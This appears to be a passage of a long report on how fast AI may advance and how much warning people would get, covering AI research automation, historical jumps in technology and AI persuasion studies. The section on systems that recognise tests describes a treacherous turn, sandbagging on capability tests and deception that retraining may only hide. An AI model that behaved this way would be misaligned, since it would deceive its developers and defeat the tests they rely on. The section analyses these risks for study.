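Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the first factor at 1. They put the third at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. The condition then holds if the second factor exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive models from the AI company Anthropic, differ by one point.

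Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for that factor, so they made a rough estimate. When Anthropic launched its coding agent in early 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's models then gained 16 points, and by 2026 its engineers were reporting a fourfold speedup, which works out to about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their speedup.

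The 9% is an average over a period when the authors believe the effect was growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. This is only an illustration, but it shows how little we can infer from the average about the latest models.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still shorten lead time considerably. At 9% per point, the three factors multiply to about 0.56, so each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually brings another 0.56% through better AI, which brings another 0.32%, and so on, until the total approaches 2.3%. If human effort and computing power kept growing as before, efficiency would grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. Lead time could therefore fall by half without an intelligence explosion.

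### What might slow the loop

Other models differ on how explosive the process could be. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, they automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The philosopher Toby Ord finds infinite growth harder to reach. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that it requires the time for one trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always take at least a few weeks, growth never becomes infinite.

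Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. This may give just as little warning as growth that does, because the point of no return lies at some finite level of ability, which either kind of growth can reach very quickly.

Several bottlenecks could stop the acceleration well short of either outcome. Cunningham and colleagues note that many algorithmic improvements help only when more computing power is available, and that experiments need computing power too. Local opposition is another bottleneck, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it speeds up the picking until it runs out of fruit it can reach. Someone who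 measured the pace of AI progress during a burst like this would underestimate how much time was left.

Progress could also accelerate in only some kinds of work. Algorithms, programs and mathematical proofs are easy to test, so AI may improve quickly at these while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of ability narrow and the second broad, and think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would produce dramatic results, but doubters could dismiss them as people dismissed Deep Blue. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a narrow system might discover a learning method that quickly made it broad.

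None of these obstacles is certain to hold. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### The evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research its systems do. In August 2026 they completed 26% of the work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The company also said it found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A doubling would require AI to do half the work instantly, or people to do their own share much faster. The index is still worth watching, because a share that grew from 1% to 26% in five months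 may soon reach 50%. Its weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite the index in a warning to governments. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They point out that only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more because companies can copy AI systems. They think years of progress could take place within months, and that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks.

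The researchers don't present an intelligence explosion as certain. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they acknowledge that limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent one, and the company scientists signed in a personal capacity. They first recommend that governments put auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on automation and the pace of progress. Governments would hardly need these measures if the signs were already easy to see.

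METR has since done an investigation of that kind at Anthropic. Its main finding, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier finding, though the low end of the range is well short of a doubling. In the worked example, a lead time of 22.6 months would shrink to 17 months if the horizon grew 1.3 times as fast, to 11 at twice the speed, and to less than 8 at three times.

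Mowshowitz also says the change was hard to see. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one step up and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration became apparent when METR included models Anthropic was using internally. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic redacted some of the findings, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't fully check the claim that METR found none.

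Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had probably already crossed the level its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had named this danger threshold in advance, as Grace recommends, but people still had to work out from a partly redacted document whether the company had passed it. OpenAI has suggested a measure that may leave less room for interpretation. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text at the end of their initial training, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the figures to pace development. Such figures would be easy to compare over time, but they measure only one stage of training and don't show whether a model is dangerous.

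Christiano no longer thinks it wise to wait. In the lectures that the podcast 80,000 Hours reprinted as Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. By the host's summary, he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and rules that would let them slow down later. His 2018 argument does not justify waiting. Weaker systems did come first, and he sees what they have shown as a reason to act before stronger ones arrive.

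### Many signs and none that stands out

Smooth progress may fail to alarm people even when it leaves them enough time to act. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the best model each month handles tasks about 19% longer than the month before, and after a year the tasks are eight times as long. Someone who compares each model only with its predecessor never sees a change large enough to justify an emergency response. A sudden jump would leave less time, but it would give people a specific event to investigate.

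Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed the most thorough version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to listen to their citizens. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. People would keep their votes and legal rights, but strikes would no longer be effective because nobody would need the strikers' labor.

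This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing power. Employers save money by replacing workers, and those that refuse may lose business to rivals. The losses also reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence public opinion and politics, which sets the rules for the economy. One of Kokotajlo's scenarios, in which profitable AI spreads through the economy until opposition blocks any slowdown, could be a stage in this process.

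The argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured how strong these effects are. They also may not go all the way, because people could own the machines, or tax them and share the proceeds, and AI advisers could help citizens notice and resist a loss of influence. Some countries whose governments depend on oil revenue are repressive, but Norway is a democracy with a large public fund. It was already a democracy when it found oil, though, which suggests that the protections need to be in place before the money arrives.

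There would be plenty of data in this scenario, since statisticians can already track the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages. It would be hard to choose the value at which a decline becomes an emergency, because each figure would be only slightly worse than the one before and would also have an ordinary explanation. Acting in time would also become harder as the decline continued, because people who have lost influence need longer to get laws changed and would have less time left to do it.

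## Why evidence of how far AI can exceed humans may come late

Tracking all of these figures would show how fast AI was taking over human work, but not how capable it could eventually become. Its limit could be slightly above the best humans or far beyond them, and the size of that gap affects how much precaution makes sense. People already manage employees who are better than they are at particular jobs, so they might also manage systems slightly better than any expert. A system as far above every expert as Stockfish is above a casual chess player would be much harder to control. The most direct evidence that such a system is possible would be the system itself, and people who waited to see one might have no time left to act.

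Most tests can't measure how far AI exceeds humans, because they use questions that people wrote and already knew the answers to. A system that knows every answer scores 100%, and so does one that knows much more. Proofs and essays have no answer key, so experts mark them, but an expert can't reliably rank two pieces of work that are both better than her own. She can also mistake a more capable system's correct answer for an error.

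OpenAI has run into both difficulties in mathematics. It turned to unsolved problems after its models saturated its existing tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In February 2026 it tried the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts later thought at least five of the attempts were probably right but rejected one OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

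### The argument in numbers

Suppose somebody gives a 50% chance to a ceiling just above human level and a 50% chance to one far above it. The odds are then 1 to 1, and Bayes' rule says how a new result changes them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the ceiling is high) / (chance of the result if the ceiling is low).

Suppose the ceiling on AI ability is either slightly above human level or far above it, and the two are equally likely at first. AI passes a school exam, then a medical exam, and then matches the best specialists. Each result is equally likely under both ceilings, so even a hundred of them would leave the odds at 1 to 1. A narrow win over the best human wouldn't change the odds either, because the low ceiling is also above human level. The odds change only when a system already well past the best humans does something that had a 40% chance under the high ceiling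 and a 10% chance under the low one. They become 4 to 1, and belief in the high ceiling rises to 80%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to 94%.

The example is too strict in assuming that no earlier evidence could separate the two hypotheses. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. This comparison can be made without building a superhuman system. It suggests that machines could think much faster than people, though it is little evidence of how much better they could think.

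The pace of progress is also evidence, since a low ceiling should make AI slow down as it approaches human level. Suppose the chance of a two-year stall near human level is 60% if the ceiling is low and 30% if it is high. If AI passes human level without a stall, someone who gave the high ceiling a 50% chance should raise that to 64%. This evidence arrives sooner than a far superhuman system would, but it is weak, and it depends on guesses that people can disagree about, as Ana and Ben did about Go.

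If AI stalls, belief in the low ceiling rises to 67% under the same numbers. That is well short of proof, because progress can stop for many other reasons. Chips or training data might run short, a government might restrict development, or researchers might need a method that nobody has found yet. The models might also still be improving after reaching the top scores on the tests, which could then no longer show the improvement. A stall would be stronger evidence if spending kept growing and several different methods stalled at the same level. Even then, someone might find a better method the following year, and progress would resume from a point close to human level.

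### Danger may not wait for superhuman quality

AI is dangerous when its abilities exceed the defences against it, even if they do not exceed those of the best humans. For example, a system without any superhuman insight may find software flaws faster than the software's owners can repair them.

AI systems can make up for ordinary ability with speed and numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents over 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each, in less than four days. Nobody knows how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's. Even if each agent was no better than a competent professional, a group that size could do centuries of work in a week, and few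 institutions have defences built for such an opponent.

It could therefore become too late to act before anyone knows how far AI can exceed humans. This makes the argument about that limit less important for policy, because a government can see that its defences are too weak for existing systems without knowing how capable later ones might become.

The argument is also weaker in fields where people can measure performance above their own level. Chess programs can play one another, so their ratings keep rising even after no human can beat them. A computer can check a mathematical proof however clever its author is. If AI becomes far superhuman in harmless fields like these before it becomes dangerous elsewhere, people will learn safely, and perhaps early, how far AI can exceed humans.

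### What OpenAI's mathematics shows

The computer check usually relies on Lean, a programming language that lets a machine verify every step of a proof. It has made claims about AI mathematics much easier to trust. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then had to admit that it had only found existing papers (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Ten months later, the company published ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each one solved or substantially advanced a long-standing problem, and Quartz (2026) reported that this time Lean had verified every step of all ten proofs.

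The much larger release of 6 October 2026 was less thoroughly checked. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that Lean had verified the main result of only 162 manuscripts, or 22%. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives about 42%, but that is the share of main results, and several manuscripts can share one main result.

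OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated two others that relied on it, and it revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven notable, and Lean had verified only one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unverified proofs to contain errors that may be serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

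Checking a proof in Lean doesn't end every argument, because people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes didn't match the written proof, though Hansen thinks the code contains a solution.

OpenAI's next major claim, on 26 October, was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Five physicists accepted it two weeks later, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the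 official prize problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. A computer check can settle whether the proof is valid, but doubters can still say that OpenAI proved something easier.

These results are much better evidence of research ability than any exam score, but they are less informative about how far AI can exceed humans. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, thinks that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, but that is still within the human range. Problems can also stay open because too few people have worked on them, so solving one does not necessarily require superhuman ability. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward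 Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

If Witten is right, the Yang–Mills result required many hours of excellent work, which thousands of copies of a human-level system could supply whether the ceiling on AI ability is low or high. Navier–Stokes may be stronger evidence of a high ceiling, because strong mathematicians had worked on it for decades. Someone who thought all the results together were one and a half times as likely under a high ceiling as under a low one would raise their probability of a high ceiling from 50% to 60%.

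The failures might help to narrow this down, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model could not solve. If the model succeeded mostly on problems that required long work and failed whenever a problem needed a new idea, its advantage would lie in stamina and numbers. But the failures would show only the limits of this model, and a later one might go further.

The manuscripts also confirm that experts can mistake strong work for weak work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician quotes a colleague who would have thrown one paper "straight into the bin". Some of those papers may deserve to be dismissed, but if a dismissed proof is correct, the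 proof checker Lean can show that it is. Military strategy and economic policy have no equivalent, so a plan better than any expert's could look like nonsense until somebody tried it.

### What the persuasion experiments show

People can measure persuasion even when they can't judge the quality of an argument, by recording how far it changes somebody's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments that did this with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

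| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. Four of the debaters were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 with coaching, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the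 AI's.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the share donated by 6.6 percentage points, while the AI increased it by 21.3 points.

The AI won by these large margins through volume rather than subtler arguments. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. AI can therefore outperform the best human persuaders by volume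 alone, and propagandists have no reason to limit its speed or length.

Five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Participants were paid volunteers exchanging text with strangers, so a trusted friend or a skilled politician speaking in person might be more persuasive than the debaters were. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI accumulate, which matters for Kokotajlo's scenario in which persuasion tools ruin public debate.

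The experiments carried little risk and give strong evidence of narrow superhuman ability, but they don't show how persuasive AI could become. The same scale has plenty of room above 13 points to measure a far more persuasive system, but only once someone has built it. The results also took eight months to reach the public, from the first conversations in October 2025 to the paper's appearance in June 2026. If AI's time horizon was doubling every four months, it doubled twice in that period.

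### Stronger models behind closed doors

Developers can also have evidence of superhuman ability for months before anyone else can see it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI put that model to work on 1 September, about the time it was releasing Astra, so anyone who judged the state of AI by the newest product was already out of date. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that a rival company's mathematical results also came from an unreleased research version of its model.

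If a company has convincing evidence in January and the public sees it in June, the company has five more months to act than a legislature does. The gap needn't be that long. OpenAI, for example, published its August results before it released the model behind them. But companies have good commercial reasons to announce a proof of a famous theorem early, and much weaker ones to announce that a model has become better at deceiving its testers. METR's investigation at Anthropic found an acceleration that wasn't visible from the released models, which suggests that outsiders need access to internal models to learn about both kinds of progress.

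### Systems that recognise a test

Outsiders with full access could still miss something if a system behaved differently when it recognised a test. Bostrom described the extreme case in *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. An AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers would have a reason to cooperate while it was weak, because they could otherwise retrain it or switch it off. Once it was strong enough to resist them, that reason would disappear. A trustworthy system would have behaved the same way up to then, so its makers could not have used the tests to distinguish between the two. A system might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests of them.

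The scenario requires a system that can recognise tests, as models increasingly do. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025), the best model studied scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. People scored 0.92. A model can recognise a test without cheating on it.

Good test results would be less reassuring if a system could recognise tests, even imperfectly. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one behaves well when it recognises a test and badly otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, ten good results in a row reduce the chance that it is dangerous to 26%. If it recognises 99%, they reduce it only to 47%.

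One objection to Bostrom is that weaker systems would attempt the same deception first and do it badly, so people would catch them. That seems likely, and the failed attempts would be useful evidence if people treated them as more than bugs. But developers who retrained a system each time they caught it might remove only the deceptions they could detect. They would catch fewer deceptions whether the system was becoming more honest or better at hiding, and they could not tell which from the test results alone.

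## What the history of technology shows about sudden advances

Tests of AI systems leave these questions open, but the records of older technologies show how often progress has jumped. Grace's group, AI Impacts, looked for such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2020), which covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs.

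AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record was 600 units and the trend was adding 2 units a year. A record of 800 five years later represents 100 years of progress in 5, so it is 95 years early. The researchers noted every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was so clear that nobody could plausibly have extended it to the new point.

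| | 10 years or more | Of these, 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps. They include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, a bridge in New York and the first nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contain at least one such jump.

Whether even some of these advances count as sudden depends on how one draws the trend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, as Grace explained in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), and against that curve the ship was only about 11 to 13 years early. A burst of AI progress could likewise look like a jump to someone who expected steady exponential growth and be on schedule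 for someone who expected growth to speed up, though both would have the same amount of time left to respond.

### The bomb and the Atlantic crossing

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The atomic bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On these rounded figures, power had been doubling every 500 years, and the bomb added about 11 doublings at once, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 on other assumptions.

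Atomic bombs brought no such jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same explosive power in an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price covers only the explosive and the bomb prices cover a whole weapon. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. This fits Christiano's expectation of smooth progress in valuable technologies. But someone who tracked only explosive power per dollar would have missed the bomb, which was dangerous because it let one aircraft destroy a city.

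Yudkowsky makes a separate argument when he compares AI to a nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that his analogy concerns how quickly a single pile goes from inert to extremely reactive. The jump in explosive power is not evidence of how quickly one AI system could improve itself.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump. Ships had held the speed record until then, and it had risen slowly for about eighty years. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in around 16 hours, about four times as fast as the best liner. Measured by the speed of carrying a military payload, their flight was some 350 years ahead of the trend. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already reach 30 miles an hour, about the record for an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly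 the 1,600 miles required. Aircraft became faster over the next 16 years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance.

Something similar happened in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft then on the route. Grace thinks somebody watching rocket speeds rise could therefore have predicted the jump. AI may have comparable thresholds. A system might be unable to finish a month-long project until it can reliably notice and repair its own mistakes, and then suddenly be able to finish many. Tests of that skill could give warning while systems were still failing tests of whole projects.

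Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year until 1987, when a new ceramic took it above 90 kelvin. It then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a sign of faster progress to come.

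### What base rate carries over to AI

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested cases, partly by offering rewards. It then favoured those that had usable data and looked likely to contain a jump, so the 32% figure is not the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. The group describes its figures as a loose upper bound, although it may have missed jumps in some trends that it studied only over short periods.

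The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias. His *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't, and he called 12 of the jumps big. He guessed that a third of those 12 would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard, or about 10% of the 50 technologies after rounding up. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the group had studied seven of the big jumps and confirmed three, a rate that would also give about 10%.

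Sempere raised his estimate for AI, giving it a 30% chance of being a technology that jumps and, if it is, a 2% chance of jumping each year. Together these give about a 5.5% chance of a jump within ten years. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way, and he had judged most of the technologies after reading little more than their Wikipedia entries.

A jump far too small for either count could also use up all the warning. In the earlier worked example, an eightfold jump in time horizon removed 12 months of lead time, but AI Impacts ignores any jump of less than ten years. The chess ratings it studied deviated from their trend by at most about four years. It also found no jump in AlexNet, the 2012 program that helped start the boom in deep learning. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team in an annual image-recognition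 contest mislabelled at least a quarter of the images in 2010 and 2011, and that AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. This put AlexNet a few years ahead of the trend, which was based on only two years of data.

A commenter on Sempere's post calculated that a secret project spending ten thousand times as much as the AI projects of the time could have pulled slightly under four years ahead, at the rate computing use was then growing. The commenter offered this as a reason to expect continuity, and by AI Impacts' standard it is one. But four years is longer than the lead time in every row of the worked example. The historical record gives some reason to doubt that AI will make a century's progress at once, but it gives little evidence about a jump of two or three years, because nobody has counted jumps that small.

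Another commenter pointed out that AI has many strategically important abilities, and a jump in any of them would matter. AI Impacts found an average of one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. At that rate, the chance that at least one of twenty independent abilities would make such a jump within ten years is 18%. The real figure could be lower, because AI abilities tend to improve together and the rate comes from trends chosen for their jumps.

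### Whether world output has ever jumped

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one, and the same test can be applied to longer periods. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) identifies two apparent cases in which output doubled within some number of years without first having doubled within four times as many. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, as farming began, probably without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution does not count as a third case, because slower doublings came first.

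Nobody recorded economic output in 10,000 BC, so the figures come mostly from estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, which go back a million years but include few data points before farming. Near the end of the period before farming, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. Doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken 45,000 years at that pace. An earlier doubling within 24,000 years is therefore unlikely, but a boom and collapse between two data points would not appear in the data. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

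If the estimates are roughly right, a takeoff faster than Christiano predicted would therefore have precedents. But two doubtful cases aren't enough to estimate how likely such a takeoff is, and they are weak evidence about how much warning people would have. A doubling over a thousand years looks abrupt compared with earlier growth, but people still had about forty generations to adapt. With a one-year doubling, a legislature would have a year to respond, even if a four-year doubling had come first.

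### From beginner to champion

If AI takes decades to progress from a beginner's level to a champion's, people have many chances to notice that it is approaching superhuman ability. AI Impacts has estimated how long this progress took in several tasks.

| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
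| Go | Above beginner by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | About 10 years |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

The early dates are the least reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a graph whose sources the researchers couldn't find. Its end date is 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's victory, because a program's rating first exceeded the best human rating that year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that a 1956 program played at beginner level partly from the effect of a demonstration on IBM's share price. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in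 Go*, Grace (2020) could establish only that programs had passed beginners by 1987.

The evidence in the last three rows is limited in different ways. Korzekwa (2020) labels the final StarCraft level "superhuman" because a program beat one strong professional, but that is a single opponent, and the program could give commands in ways people can't. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, systems started just below the experts, so the ten years cover only the top of the human range. For photographs, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) compares programs with only five untrained volunteers and one trained annotator. According to MIT's *Image recognition accuracy*, programs that did well on such image collections could still do worse than people in practical use.

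Mathematics may provide a much faster example in 2026, if Gowers is right about AI's rise from mediocre doctoral student to top researcher. But this is one mathematician's judgement, not a measurement, and it doesn't cover the earlier progress from beginner to doctoral student.

How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability also depends on the starting point. Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level to champion level. But *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) points out that they took only six months to go from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol. Anyone who would have worried about a competent amateur program had decades of warning, but those waiting for a professional to lose had half a year. Doubters are more likely to wait for a professional to lose, so the time left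 after clear evidence arrives can be much shorter than the full crossing.

When an AI system takes many years to pass through the range of human ability, people have time to compare it with human players and learn its weaknesses. If it takes only three years, the progress might appear in just two or three annual tests. But even slow progress doesn't protect people if an ability, such as fraud, becomes dangerous well below the level of the best humans.

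Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they passed the best humans. They gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. This is some evidence against a general capability ceiling near human level, though ratings from computer tournaments may not be fully comparable with human ones. Draughts does have a low ceiling. In 2007, 13 years after a program matched the human champion, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

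### Who was surprised by flight and the bomb

Yudkowsky's story about Wilbur Wright has a good source. In November 1908, Wright told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The figure is uncertain, because Wright was recalling the remark seven years later, and Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, gives it as a thousand years.

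Wright's pessimism followed a disappointing summer in which the brothers' glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured wing shapes themselves, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control. They applied for a patent in March 1903, nine months before they flew under power. Wright's forecast was badly wrong, but he had corrected it about a year before that flight.

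The public took years to believe that the Wright brothers had flown. In October 1905 the brothers made a 24-mile flight near Dayton, Ohio, but three months later *Scientific American* still doubted their claims. Most doubters were convinced only after Wilbur flew before crowds in France in August 1908, nearly five years after the first powered flight. The brothers partly caused the delay by avoiding demonstrations while they looked for buyers.

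The Fermi story comes from the recollections of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who worked with Fermi. In early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky describes this as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. The number matches Szilard's account, but one success hardly discredits a one-in-ten forecast. Fermi also changed his mind within months, after experiments showed that splitting uranium released neutrons. He then worked for more than three years before achieving a chain reaction in December 1942.

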